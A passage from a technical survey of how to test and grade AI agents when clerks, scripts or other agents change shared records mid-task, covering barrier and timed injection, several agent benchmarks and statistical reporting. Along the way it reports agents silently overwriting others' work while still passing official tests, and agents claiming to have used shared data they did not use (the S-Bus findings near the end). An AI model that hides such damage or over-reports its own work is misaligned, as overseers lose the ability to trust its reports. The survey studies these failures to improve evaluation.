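In 100 overlapping trials, this version wrongly deleted the file every time, just like the original. The version that worked takes the lock first, then runs a new command to look for references. It made no wrong deletions in any schedule and raised the median time from 2.11 to 2.31 milliseconds. However, it works only if every program that adds a reference takes the same lock. Testing only the agent's write path is therefore not enough, because an old script that skips the lock would bring the fault back.

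Permissions raise a similar problem when another service manages them. In the barrier trials, software that checked a permission with an authorization service and then wrote to the database made an unsafe write every time someone revoked the permission between the check and the write. The guard on the database couldn't prevent this because the permission wasn't stored there.

### Cognitive serializability

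*When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) tries to define correctness for actions that depend on facts in several systems. Its example is a purchasing agent that reads stock levels, a supplier's certificate, a spending policy and a manager's approval. A serializable database protects the stock levels but can't detect that the certifier withdrew the certificate while the agent was running.

Their standard, strict cognitive serializability, requires that everything the agent relied on was still true together when it acted. Let $J$ be the set of things the agent saw while reasoning, $v_x$ the value it saw for item $x$, and $S_x(t)$ the actual value at time $t$. In its simplest form, the standard requires a moment $s$, before the write becomes permanent at time $d$, such that

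$$S_x(t) = v_x \quad \text{for every } x \in J \text{ and every } t \in [s, d]$$

The database changes must also be serializable, and the policy must be the one the agent saw. Meeting the standard would require the certifier to promise not to withdraw the certificate until the order was final.

Like a version guard, this rule rejects actions that are still acceptable. He and Yu therefore define a weaker rule that lets the facts change as long as the action is acceptable under all the current values together. Checking each change separately isn't enough. Suppose a company has 20 units on order and a limit of 100, and an agent wants to order 60 more. If only the amount on order changes, rising to 35, the new total of 95 is within the limit. If only the limit changes, dropping to 85, the total of 80 is also within it. If both change, the total is 95 and the limit is 85, so the order should fail.

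He and Yu tested a prototype on 28 scripted sequences of events and report that it gave the specified outcome in all of them. One of these results is plainly wrong. They count the prototype as correct for accepting an order of 60 with 45 already committed, which brings the total to 105, over the limit of 80. Elsewhere in the paper, they use the same numbers as an example of an order to reject. The mistake may be only in the write-up, but until someone explains it, the perfect score is weak evidence that the prototype works.

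Their theory is more useful, particularly a short proof about the limits of any guard. Suppose two situations look identical to a guard, but an action is right in one and wrong in the other. If the guard ever allows the action in the first, it will sometimes allow it in the second, so it can be safe only by blocking the action in both. This is why the quota hazard got past all of ShiftGuard's guards, none of which checked the quota. He and Yu accept the same limit for their own system, whose guarantees don't cover a fact that its designers failed to register.

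### What a blocked agent does next

When a guard blocks a write, the agent has to decide what to do about it, and the model matters again. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models, the original three and Llama-3.2-3B, a second turn after a block. In every case the change had made the action wrong, so no retry was safe. They varied what the software told the agent:

| Notice to the agent | Share of blocks after which it tried again |
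|---|---|
| The version changed, with a reading from a copy that may be out of date | 48.2% |
| The version changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
| A condition failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, with its current value | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement came from giving the agent current information and telling it that a condition had failed. Naming the condition reduced the rate by another 3.6 points, less than the five points the researchers had set in advance as the minimum meaningful difference. The models also differed greatly, with Llama-3.2-3B trying again 96.5% of the time after the least informative notice and Phi-4-mini 21.8%. Larger models may well do better, but nobody tested any in this part of the study.

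These figures count attempts, not damage. A predicate guard would block the same action again, so an agent that kept retrying would only waste time. A version guard gives less protection, because once the agent has read the record at version 18, the guard accepts a retry based on that version even if validation has failed. Safety then depends on whether the agent understood what it read.

The experiment also doesn't test for the opposite mistake, giving up when the agent should retry. Every retry in the experiment was wrong, so an agent that gave up after any refusal would have scored perfectly. In the shop, that agent would leave the customer without her refund.

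## Adding simulated writers to a test

A test with a simulated clerk can be repeatable even if its timing varies. If the clerk adds 50 to the balance after the agent has read it, the write happens at a slightly different time in each run because the model's response time varies. But every agent encounters the change at the same point in its work.

The tester has to decide who the other writer is, what triggers the write, whether the agent is notified, and whether the clock runs while the model generates its output.

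### Who makes the change

The simplest writer is a script. It makes the same change every time and takes almost no compute to run, but it can't react to the agent. If the agent overwrites the clerk's 50, a real clerk might notice and add it again, but a script would not.

A simulated user is a language model that plays a person and may have tools of its own. It can answer questions and follow the agent's instructions, so it suits tasks where the agent has to ask someone else to act. It also makes mistakes, so the agent may fail because the simulated user did something no real customer would do.

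The writer can also be another agent with its own task, like the canary agent in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues. This is closest to how a company with several agents works, but it is hard to repeat because both models' behaviour varies. Running the agents in lockstep removes some of the variation. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) compared lockstep with free-running agents that shared a memory, and the agents looked up each other's entries in much the same way in both cases. Lockstep didn't fix the order completely, because each write became visible as soon as its call returned, so a slower agent could see what its partner had written in the same round.

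### What sets it off

A clock is the easiest trigger to program, but the change will come at different points in different agents' work. Suppose the clerk adds 50 after twenty seconds. An agent that reads the account after ten seconds will have an outdated balance when it writes. An agent that reads the policy first and the account after thirty seconds sees the current balance of 150. Both may end with the correct 170, but only the first had to deal with a balance that changed after it was read.

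A state condition triggers the change when the environment reaches a certain state, for example when the order's status becomes "refund in progress". The timing of the change then depends on the agent's progress instead of its speed. The agent may still reach that state without having read the fact that is about to change.

To be sure that the agent has seen the old value, the tester has to trigger the simulated write when the agent reads that value. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, because clerks don't wait for an agent to look at an account before they change it.

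### Notices and thinking time

The test measures whether the agent responds to a message if one announces the simulated writer's change, and whether the agent checks the system again before acting if none does. An agent may be good at one and bad at the other. Live systems usually announce some changes, such as a customer's reply, but not others, such as a new balance, so a tester who wants to predict performance on a particular system should announce the same kinds of changes that system does.

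If the simulated clock stops while the model generates text, the simulated writers get no more time to make changes when the model is slow than when it is fast. If the clock runs, speed matters as it would on a live system, but the score also depends partly on how busy the model provider's servers are during the test. A tester could avoid this dependence by advancing the clock a fixed number of simulated seconds for each token (unit of text) the model generates.

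### A barrier test of the account

Barrier injection puts the other writer's change into the agent's window every time. In the shop, the harness can do this by holding back the agent's next tool call until the clerk has finished:

```
barrier_test(agent, change):
    set the balance to 100
    fired = false
    give the agent its task: refund 20 for the damaged parcel

    for each tool call the agent makes:
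        run the call and return the result to the agent
        if the call read the account and fired is false:
            hold the agent's next call
            apply the change              # e.g. the clerk adds 50
            check that the database has stored it
            fired = true
            release the agent's next call

    when the agent stops:
        return fired, final balance
```

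This test measures what happens when a race occurs. Nearly every run contains one, so a few dozen runs are enough to distinguish an agent that usually overwrites the clerk's changes from one that rarely does.

The result depends heavily on when the change happens between the agent's first read and its write. In the version above, the change comes right after the first read, so an agent that reads the account again before writing will find 150. If the harness instead applies the clerk's credit after the agent submits its write but just before the write takes effect, no agent can avoid the error, and the test only checks the write path.

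Suppose an agent's write takes effect 40 seconds after it first reads an account, and it rereads the account eight seconds before the write. The agent handles any change made before the second read but fails whenever the change comes after it. If a single change is equally likely to happen at any moment in the 40 seconds, the agent fails 8/40, or 20%, of runs. Estimating that rate requires testing changes at several points in the window, because testing only early changes would give a failure rate of 0% and testing only late ones would give 100%.

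If the shop's software locks the account while the agent's write goes through, the clerk can't make the change, and a harness that waits for the clerk will wait forever. Zheng and colleagues gave their simulated writer 250 milliseconds to get past a lock. If it failed, the harness applied the change after the agent's write and recorded that the change had come too late for the intended race.

A barrier can also pause the other writer partway through a change. In some runs of *Read Boundaries in Agent Memory* (2026), a study of the software that stores agents' memories, the harness paused a lookup after it had retrieved an old passage but before it had collected the related entries. In other runs, the harness paused an update after the first part of the change had gone through. In the shop, the tester could pause the clerk between approving the refund and adding the 20, to see whether the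 agent pays the refund again.

Some runs never trigger the simulated writer's change, for example because the agent calls a tool that adds 20 to the balance without ever reading it. This is a sensible way to do the job, so the tester should report such runs separately instead of discarding them.

### A timed test of the account

Timed injection lets the clerk write at random moments, at an average rate that the tester sets:

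```
timed_test(agent, rate, mix, seed):
    set the balance to 100
    schedule = random write times at the given rate, drawn from seed
    choose a type for each write from mix     # credit, note, ...
    start the clock, the agent and the clerk together
    record the time of every read and write

    when the agent stops:
        stop the clerk
        hit = the clerk wrote to the account between the
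              agent's first read of it and the agent's write
        expected = 100 + 20 + all credits the clerk has added
        return hit, (final balance equals expected)
```

This test measures how often the agent fails at a given load. The seed reproduces the clerk's schedule but not the collisions, because the agent may be a few seconds faster or slower the next time. The tester can, however, reproduce the failure rate over many runs.

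At realistic write rates, this method needs many runs. With one write an hour and a 40-second window, only about 1.1% of runs contain a collision, so a tester who wanted 50 collisions would need around 4,500 runs. A barrier test would produce them in about 50 runs. The tester could make the clerk write more often, but then several writes may land in one window, which changes the task.

Combining the methods usually takes fewer resources. The barrier test measures how often the agent fails after each type of change, and change logs or a timed test with a scripted agent measure how often each type falls in the window. The earlier model of the gap needs both rates. A tester who uses only barriers can badly misjudge the risk. When Zheng and colleagues forced an invalidating change into the gap between check and write, checking first never helped, but when changes were randomly timed, checking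 first kept unsafe writes to at most 0.2% of attempts.

### The same task with and without the change

When an agent fails a barrier test, the clerk may have had nothing to do with it. The agent might have misread the refund policy. To find out, the tester runs the same task in several versions, or arms, that differ only in what the clerk does. With a tool that sets a new balance, they could look like this:

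| What the clerk does after the agent reads 100 | Type of change | Correct final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 120 |
| Adds a note to the account, which raises its version number | Benign | 120 |
| Adds 50 for an older complaint | Invalidating | 170 |
| Pays the same refund of 20 | Invalidating | 120, with no write by the agent |

If an agent fails 10% of runs with no change and 60% of runs in which the clerk enters the credit of 50, the change accounts for 50 percentage points of the failure rate. Without the no-change runs, a tester might attribute all 60 points to the clerk.

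The benign arm detects the opposite fault, in which an agent gives up whenever anything has changed. Such an agent passes every run where the clerk has already paid the refund, because doing nothing is then correct, but it fails in the benign arm, where the clerk has only added a note. A version guard with no retry would produce the same results, so the tester also needs a log of refused writes to tell whether the agent or the software caused the failure.

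Comparing the arms task by task also helps. If some tasks are much harder than others, this removes the differences in difficulty from the comparison, so the tester needs fewer runs.

### Gaia2

Gaia2, the simulated smartphone described at the start, has the most elaborate system of scheduled changes. It arranges events in a graph, where an arrow from one event to another means the second can't happen until the first has. For example, a friend's reply can be set to arrive one minute after the agent writes to her. Other events depend on a condition, such as a ride cancellation that happens only if the agent has booked a ride.

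The simulation's clock includes the time the model spends generating text. The software pauses the simulation during each response and then moves the clock forward by the generation time, which keeps server outages from affecting the result. When the agent chooses to wait, the clock jumps from one event to the next, so a task that would take hours can finish in minutes.

The tester also chooses which changes trigger a notification to the agent. At the lowest of three levels, only the user's own messages do. At the middle level, the default, new emails, chat messages and calendar changes do too. At the highest level, even new products in the shop trigger one. At every level, the agent can still open an app and check for changes itself.

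Froger and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents, but one comparison shows how much timing affects results. In tasks with deadlines, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting scored 0.0%. When they removed the time spent generating text and changed nothing else, it scored 34.4%. Claude 4 Sonnet, which was faster, went from 8.1% to 26.7%, so it outscored GPT-5 only when generation time counted.

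Gaia2 has no similar comparison for changes in the environment. GPT-5 completed 69.2% of the tasks that mainly require a long series of actions and 40.4% of those where it had to adapt to an event, but these are different tasks, and the second group may be harder for other reasons. Nobody ran the adaptation tasks without the events. The noisy version reuses existing tasks, but it adds tool failures and altered tools as well as stray emails, so any of these could explain a lower score.

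The default notices also limit what the adaptation tasks measure. When the friend proposes a new time for the viewing, a notice of her message appears in the agent's context. An agent could do well on such tasks and still overwrite the clerk's credit with 120, because it gets no notice of the credit. A designer could test for this on the platform by scheduling a change and leaving it out of the notices.

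### STT-Arena

*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when a change ruins their plan. In one example, an agent has to buy the cheapest flight, but the prices change before it has finished. Each of the 227 tasks has at least one trigger, with a condition and an effect. As soon as the environment's state, the time or the location meets the condition, the software applies the effect, which may alter the data or make a tool unavailable.

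Language models wrote most of the tasks, so Hui and colleagues used two agents and human reviewers to check them. One agent wrote a plan assuming that nothing would change. A second agent carried out that plan while the environment changed, and checked that the trigger fired when it should, that the change had the specified effect, and that the plan no longer reached the goal. People then reviewed the tasks that passed. This ensures that every change is invalidating, at least for the first agent's plan.

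The best model, Claude 4.6 Opus, completed 35.4% of the tasks. None of the models that Hui and colleagues gave eight attempts per task solved half the tasks. Models coped fairly well with an expired deadline or a simple shift of resources, but badly when one failure led to others. Hui and colleagues compared failed and successful runs and found that agents often kept repeating steps from the old plan, mistook the cause of an error, or adapted once and stopped without checking that the result met the new constraints. An agent could, for example, mistake a policy restriction for a badly formed request.

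Hui and colleagues also removed the triggers and ran four models on the resulting static tasks. All four scored higher, and their ranking changed. This is closer to a proper control than anything in Gaia2, but it doesn't isolate the effect of an unexpected change, because they had to rewrite the success conditions for the static version and recovering from a trigger takes extra steps. Even an agent that knew about the change from the start would probably do worse than on the static task. Adding a condition where the environment starts in its changed state would show how much of the difference in scores comes from the surprise.

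Two other features make the results hard to apply to the shop's account. Many of the changes cause a tool to return an error, so the agent learns that something is wrong, whereas a lost update looks like success. And since none of the changes are benign, an agent isn't penalized for abandoning its plan whenever it sees one.

Training seems to reduce these failures. A 4-billion-parameter model improved from 10.6% to 25.1% after training on edited examples in which agents looked for the cause of a failure and checked the state again. However, its training tasks came from the same kind of pipeline, so part of the gain may come from learning to expect a change in every task.

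### τ²-bench

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes telecom tasks in which the second writer is a simulated customer. The customer has a simulated phone, with 15 tools that change it and 15 that read it, and the agent works on the phone company's records. If mobile data has stopped working, the agent may have to enable roaming on the account and also persuade the customer to turn off airplane mode.

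When the agent asks what the phone's status bar shows, the model playing the customer calls a tool and reports the answer, so it has less opportunity to make one up. Reviewers found errors by the simulated customer in 16% of 50 telecom conversations, compared with 40% of 50 shop conversations in which the customer had no tools. In 6% of the telecom conversations, the error made the task impossible.

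Barres and colleagues compared the normal set-up with one in which the agent controlled the phone itself. Working through the customer lowered the success rate by 18 points for GPT-4.1 and 25 points for o4-mini, both 2025 models. GPT-4.1 completed only 34% of the tasks when it worked through the customer.

This drop can't be attributed to the second writer alone. The agent that worked alone also received a ticket summarizing the problem and the criteria for success, while the other agent had to ask for this information. Explaining a setting to a customer who finds phones confusing is hard even if nothing changes unexpectedly. The customer's errors may also account for a few points.

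Races can't occur in τ²-bench because only one party acts at a time. The agent's tools and the customer's tools mostly work on separate databases, so neither can overwrite the other's entries the way the agent overwrites the clerk's credit. The benchmark tests whether an agent can work with somebody who shares control, which is a different skill from protecting a record that somebody else may change.

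### EnvOS

Gaia2 and STT-Arena don't guarantee that an agent has read a value before it changes. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, built their tests around that guarantee. Their agents work in a simulated office through a browser, on one of two jobs. In the clinic job, the agent combines information from emails, a calendar and a booking portal to book a suitable appointment, and the location of a session changes before it confirms. In the insurance job, the agent approves a claim, and the policy's limit changes before it enters the amount. The correct amount is

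$$\min(\text{claimed} - \text{deductible},\ \text{current limit})$$

A run goes as follows:

1. The agent opens the page with the original location or limit. When the application serves that page, it arms the trigger.
2. The harness separately records what it delivered to the model, because a served page may never reach the model.
3. The agent opens the booking or approval form. This request sets off the change, which the database applies once.
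4. Before the final step, the agent sees whatever extra information its test condition allows. It can always go back to the original page, which now shows the new value.
5. The agent confirms the booking or approves the claim, and the grader examines the database as it stands at that moment.

If the change came before step 1, the agent would never have had an outdated value, so a wrong booking would have some other cause. The records can show the order of events and what information reached the model, but not whether the model used that information.

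#### Testing the test

Before any model runs, EnvOS checks each task with scripts. One script follows a correct route to the end, which proves that the task is still possible after the change. Other scripts are deliberately flawed. For instance, one relies only on the final screen and must fail when that screen doesn't show the new value. The grader must also accept good records and reject damaged ones, such as a record where the change fired twice. If a check can't run, EnvOS doesn't admit the task.

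After each run, the software checks first whether the run was valid, then whether the agent succeeded. If the promised information never reached the model, the researchers replace the run, up to a limit set in advance. If the agent runs out of its 48 actions in the clinic or 40 in the insurance office, the run counts as a failure. If the change never happens, the clinic study replaces the run, while the insurance study counts it as a failure. Separate code then recalculates the result from the saved records.

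These precautions found 11 defects during development. Seven affected code that had already graded a model's run. Without the precautions, some of the resulting errors could have been mistaken for facts about the agent.

The EnvOS grader can still make mistakes. An agent built on Gemini received the rules and some saved runs, and produced 39 damaged records to test it. The grader caught 25, accepted 12 as clean and gave no verdict on two. It also rejected 3 of 16 good records. Simple log checks caught only 4 of the 39 damaged records. Kadu and colleagues dispute 19 of the Gemini agent's expected verdicts, but they report the original score. GPT-6 designed another set from the rules alone, and the grader accepted none of its 26 damaged records.

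#### What the agents did

In the clinic, Kadu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on the same 16 tasks under three conditions. The location changed in all of them, and only the information on the final screen differed:

| Information before the agent confirms the booking | Successful bookings |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to check the session, with a link to its page | 2 of 16 |
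| The same reminder and link, with the current location | 15 of 16 |

When the reminder left out the location, Opus followed the link in only one of 16 runs. The advantage of showing the location is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003 after correction for all twelve tests in the study). It could be because the new location contradicts what the agent read earlier and so attracts its attention, or because the agent doesn't have to return to the session's page.

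The insurance job had two conditions, with and without the current policy on the approval screen:

| Model | No extra information | Current policy shown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Opus looked up the policy again in all ten runs where it got no extra information, although it had failed every comparable run in the clinic. The most likely reason is that the insurance instructions refer to the policy in force at the time of approval, while the clinic instructions contain nothing similar. An agent's tendency to check again therefore seems to depend on the task, so a result from one task may not hold on another.

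The evidence for the other two models is weaker than it looks. Sonnet's improvement was significant in its planned test (p = 0.008) but not after correction for twelve tests (p = 0.08), though the researchers chose those twelve after seeing the insurance results. Gemini's improvement was just short of significant even before correction. Gemini also received its screenshots differently from the Claude models, so the table isn't a fair ranking.

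The value changed in every main condition, so EnvOS measures the effect of displaying it, not the effect of the change. In the few control runs, Opus completed all three clinic tasks in which an unrelated session moved, but its final screen showed the location in those runs. A full set of runs with no change and nothing extra on the screen would show how many of the 16 failures the moving session caused.

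### Realistic writers

EnvOS changes one value at the worst moment, which is a good way to test whether an agent checks for changes. To estimate how often an agent will fail at a particular company, a tester needs simulated writers that behave like that company's staff and programs.

The tester could take a few hundred past refunds from the shop's change log and, for each one, count the changes other people made between the first look at the account and the credit. Someone who knows the work then has to label those changes as benign or invalidating. Agents may take much more or less time than clerks to do the same job, so the tester should measure the time between first look and credit for the agent and take only the pattern of writes from the log.

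The share of benign changes will often be high. Lyu and colleagues argue that most changes to the many things an agent reads are harmless, as when another program adds a line to a log file the agent has scanned. A test in which half of all changes are invalidating would then exaggerate the danger of unguarded writes and understate how often a version guard interrupts useful work. They also note that agents may run for hours or days, so the windows in a test with ten-second tasks may be far too short.

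The timing of writes matters as well as their average rate. *Read Boundaries in Agent Memory* used one schedule with three updates about 21 seconds apart and another with four updates within 0.3 seconds. If each pattern repeated every minute on the shop's account and an agent had a ten-second window, the three spread-out writes would hit half of all windows and the four bunched writes would hit about 17%. A timed test with independent random writes at the same rates would give 39% and 49%, wrongly ranking the bunched pattern as more likely to hit a window.

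Replaying sequences from the log preserves these bursts. It also preserves cases where one event brings both the agent and the clerk to the same account, if the tester lines up each sequence with the customer's original complaint. But most logs record writes and not reads, so they don't show what the clerk knew at the time. A replayed clerk also can't react to what the agent does. If the clerk paid a refund in the log and the agent pays it first in the test, a real clerk might see the credit and stop, but the replay pays the customer again.

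## Scoring a run when others also wrote

The grader for a frozen test of the shop's refund checks for a balance of 120. If the clerk adds 50 during the run, an agent that overwrites the clerk's credit leaves 120 and wrongly passes, while an agent that preserves it leaves 170 and wrongly fails.

The tests that come with a coding task can have the same fault. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) changed software projects while coding agents worked on them. In one run, a collaborator added an interface to Django that controls when database migration steps can be combined. GPT-5.6 Sol used the interface at first, then removed it while fixing the original bug. All 39 original tests passed, and only an extra check for the collaborator's interface revealed the loss. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a run in which one agent replaced two files in a shared folder with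 a different layout, and the finished program still passed the official test. That result may be a fair score for the program, but it doesn't show the overwrite or the extra work it caused.

In a barrier test with one scripted credit, the tester can change the expected balance to 170. In a timed test, the clerk may write several times or not at all, so the grader has to work out the right answer for each run.

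### Any result that some order allows

A grader can use serializability as its test and accept any final state that the same tasks, done correctly, could have produced one after another. The account reaches 170 whether the agent or the clerk goes first, so the grader accepts only 170. It also rejects the canary run that Lyu and colleagues recorded.

The correct result sometimes depends on who writes first. Suppose the shop caps balances at 160 and postpones any credit that would exceed the cap. The correct balance is then 120 if the agent goes first and 150 if the clerk does, and 170 is wrong. But a lost update also leaves 120, so the grader needs to check what each writer read. The clerk would have read 120 if the agent had really gone first, but read 100 in the lost update.

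Ten tasks can run in 3,628,800 different orders. If the clerk's ten writes follow a fixed script, only the agent's place among them varies, which leaves 11 orders to check.

This method can pass an action that relied on an outdated fact. Suppose a manager suspends refunds while the agent is reasoning, and the agent then pays the refund. The final state is the same as if the agent had finished before the suspension, so the run passes. The run is serializable in the database sense, but a shop that suspects fraud would probably consider it a failure. It would fail under He and Yu's stricter rule, which requires the facts to still hold when the agent acts.

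### Conditions that every correct run must meet

A tester can instead write conditions for the final state. Two are enough for the account:

- The balance equals the opening balance plus every credit that anyone issued.
- The customer has exactly one refund for the damaged parcel.

The lost update breaks the first condition because it leaves 120 instead of 170 (100 + 50 + 20). The second condition is necessary because an agent that does nothing leaves 150, which satisfies the first.

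To check the first condition, the grader needs a record of credits that doesn't depend on the balance. In a simulated test, the harness has a record of what the clerk added. A live system that stores only a balance may have no such record, and a weaker condition, such as requiring that the balance never go below zero, would not catch the lost update.

Some conditions have to cover several changes together. *Global Coherence* (2026), a theoretical paper on teams of agents, points out that individually valid changes can combine into an invalid state, as when agents spend from a shared budget. If the daily refund limit is 100, two refunds of 60 are each within it but together exceed it.

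The grader in SWE-Shift checks a long list of conditions, including that the agent finished the task, preserved other people's valid work and avoided prohibited side effects. A run fails if it breaks any applicable condition. Like the predicate guard, such a grader doesn't catch damage its designers didn't think of.

### A log of who wrote what

If the database records every write with its author, the lost update is easy to see:

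| Writer | Balance before | Balance after |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 100 | 150 |
| Agent | 150 | 120 |

The agent was supposed to add 20, but its write subtracted 30. An evaluator can also use the log to detect that the refund was paid after the suspension, if the log records both changes and their times.

A log also helps when someone else did the agent's work. Suppose the clerk pays the refund of 20 and the agent crashes without writing anything. The balance is 120 and the customer has one refund, so a grader that looks only at the final state passes the run. The safe-completion rate of Zheng and colleagues also counts such outcomes as correct. A tester can avoid crediting the agent with them by reporting both the share of runs that ended correctly and the share in which the agent did its part.

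| Run | Balance | Frozen grader | Some serial order | Conditions | Write log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent overwrites the clerk's 50 | 120 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Agent preserves the clerk's 50 | 170 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Agent pays after the manager suspends refunds | 120 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Clerk pays the 20, agent crashes | 120 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass, but no write by the agent |

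A grader can't tell from a log of writes alone whether the agent crashed or saw the clerk's refund and rightly stopped, so the grader needs the agent's reads and final message too. The log is also of little use if the agent and the clerk write through the same application account, because every entry then lists the same author.

The agent's transcript can't replace the log, because it may not show the order in which actions took effect. Khan studied 33 turns in which a model requested several actions that depended on each other, and LangGraph's ToolNode ran them in parallel. The actions took effect in the wrong order in 24 turns, but the transcript listed the results in the right order in all 33. The tools' delays were simulated, so the rate with real tools could differ.

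### Searching a trace for stale reads

If the log includes reads, a program can search it for stale ones. Khan wrote such a checker and used Verus, a tool for proving properties of programs, to show that it reports a stale read exactly when the log contains one under Khan's definition. The proof doesn't cover gaps in the log, so the checker will miss any stale read that the log omits. The checker is also less exact for work that depends on a retracted plan, because an ordinary log doesn't record which operations someone later cancelled. In such cases it can raise false alarms, for example about a value that was in memory before logging began.

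This checker produced the rates of 100%, 35% and 1% for the three GPT-4o set-ups described earlier. The rates show that the checker can distinguish between designs, but Khan warns that they don't show how common stale reads are.

Khan also ran six scenarios modelled on public examples for agent frameworks. The checker found stale reads in 90 of 100 sessions with a shared workspace and in none of 500 sessions where agents shared no changeable data. Khan concedes that much of this contrast follows from the definition, which requires shared data that can change.

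A more informative test used recorded runs from the MAST study of multi-agent failures. Khan's software could convert 600 of the 1,242 runs into a usable form, and the checker found no stale reads in them. Few of these runs had one agent reading shared data that another might change. The result is evidence against Yang and colleagues' claim that stale reads cause MAST's misalignment failures, but more than half of the runs remain unchecked.

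Failing every run that contains a stale read would be too strict, because some agents' decisions don't depend on the value they read. In the set-up with the 100% rate, the checker reported 143 stale reads, all by agents that had read a shared document before anyone had written it. When Khan substituted the current text, only the reviewing agent's 43 decisions changed (30% of the total).

### Model judges and agents' own reports

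In that experiment a language model judged whether two free-text answers amounted to different decisions, and a person agreed with it on 59 of 60 cases. *S-Bus*, another paper by Khan, gives more reason for caution. Agents running on GPT-4o-mini had to list, after every step, which items of shared data they had used. Two judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then assessed 400 pairs of a step and an item. Their agreement was 0.46 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

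$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

The main judge and a human annotator both gave a clear yes or no on 93 pairs, which were less than a quarter of the sample and the easier cases. They agreed on 90 of these, compared with about half expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.93. With the unclear cases included, kappa was 0.69.

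The agents hadn't used 32% of the items they claimed to have used, according to the model judge, or 49%, according to the human annotator. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and newer ones may report more accurately. Still, a tester should check the record before accepting an agent's statement that it took the clerk's credit into account.

What an agent relied on also matters for version checks, which can guarantee a serializable result only for the facts they cover. *Global Coherence* describes recording everything a proposal depended on as the hard part for an LLM agent. A server can log what the agent fetched, but the agent may ignore that data or use something it fetched long before. In one S-Bus workload, requests made in the same step covered only 26% of the agents' references to shared items. Keeping the log for the whole session raised this to 99.8%, although that figure relies on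 the agents' inflated reports.

With such a log, a server can count risky writes without a judge. In another S-Bus experiment, four agents designed parts of a data pipeline, and the server checked at each write whether anything the agent had fetched had since changed. This was true of 590 of 639 writes. When the server rejected such writes, none of the 638 it accepted had this problem, as one would expect. The experiment didn't measure whether the 590 writes made the designs worse.

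Preventing overwrites doesn't guarantee a sensible result. When four S-Bus agents wrote to the same record, such as an investment plan, a judge found contradictions in all 90 results with version checks and in 77 of 90 without them. A plausible explanation is that the checks preserved every agent's contribution, including those that contradicted each other. The exact difference is uncertain because nobody had compared this judge's ratings with human ones.

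### Matched runs

To measure the effect of a change, Huang and colleagues save an agent's history and files partway through a task and resume twice from the same point, once with the change and once without it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67.35% of the unchanged continuations and 24.79% of the changed ones. It succeeded in both halves of 20.34% of the pairs. Let $C_i$ be 1 if the unchanged half of pair $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, $S_i$ the same for the changed half, and $w_i$ the pair's weight. The share of successes that survive the change is

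$$\frac{\sum_i w_i C_i S_i}{\sum_i w_i C_i}$$

which comes to 30.2% for Astra. The figures also imply that 47.0% of pairs succeeded only without the change and 4.5% only with it. Not all of the drop comes from the interruption itself, because the changed task can involve more work and the grader applies extra checks to it.

Matching can also reduce the number of runs. If a share $b$ of pairs succeeds only without the change and a share $c$ only with it, the variance of the measured difference over $n$ independent pairs is

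$$\frac{b + c - (b - c)^2}{n}$$

For Astra this is about $0.33/n$, 18% lower than the $0.41/n$ for unmatched runs. The reduction is larger when the same tasks tend to succeed or fail in both conditions. Khan matched sessions by workload and random seed to measure the overhead of an optimistic commit guard. The matched sessions showed that the guard increased token use by about 8% on one workload, which comparing overall averages had missed.

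In a timed test, comparing the runs that were hit by one of the clerk's writes with those that weren't can't replace matching. Runs with longer windows are hit more often, and a window may be long because the task is hard and slows the agent down. Runs on hard tasks would fail more often even if the clerk's writes were harmless.

### Runs that are not independent

Repeating one refund task 100 times gives less information than running 100 different tasks. If the agent misunderstands the task, it may fail all 100 runs for the same reason. The usual correction divides the number of runs by $1 + (m - 1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of runs per task and $\rho$ measures how similar results are within a task.

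Zheng and colleagues ran 3,520 barrier trials per guard, 220 from each of 16 task templates. If $\rho$ were only 0.1, these trials would provide about as much information as 154 independent ones. To account for this, they compute confidence intervals by resampling whole templates. They draw 16 templates at random with replacement, keep all the trials from each and recalculate the result. They repeat this 2,000 times and use the spread of the results as the interval.

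Runs can also affect each other directly. If a tester runs two agents on one database to save time, each becomes a concurrent writer for the other. A careless agent might overwrite a careful agent's work and lower the careful agent's score, making the two look more alike than they are. Preparing one run can also disturb another, as in the timed trials, where set-up writes kept triggering the global-epoch guard. Giving each run its own copy of the database solves the problem. A tester who wants to study agents that share a system should count each whole session as one observation, however many tasks it includes. Experiments with real users have the same problem of interference when customers share clerks and stock.

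### When no run fails

A test with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of $n$ independent runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Khan's runtime for handling retracted plans left behind no work that depended on a retracted plan in 120 sessions, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 2.5%. S-Bus survived the failure of its main server in all 30 trials, but its failure rate could still be as high as about 10%.

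The bound requires independent trials. If every trial of a template had the same outcome, 3,520 trials from 16 templates would count as only 16, and the upper bound would be 17% instead of 0.09%. Resampling the templates wouldn't help, because without any failures every resample gives a failure rate of zero.

For failures that other writers cause, $n$ should also include only the runs in which someone wrote during the window. Suppose an agent completes 300 timed runs on the account without a failure, and the hit rate is 1.1%. Its overall failure rate is probably below 1%, but only about three runs had a hit. With three hits and no failures, the failure rate after a hit could still be as high as 63%. Lowering that bound to 1% requires about 300 hits without a failure, which is practical at this hit rate only with barriers.

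### What to report

A single success rate applies only to the write rate and window lengths of one test. To let others adapt the result to their own systems, the tester should report the parts separately, with the number of runs behind each. With invented figures, the account test might give:

| Measurement | Result |
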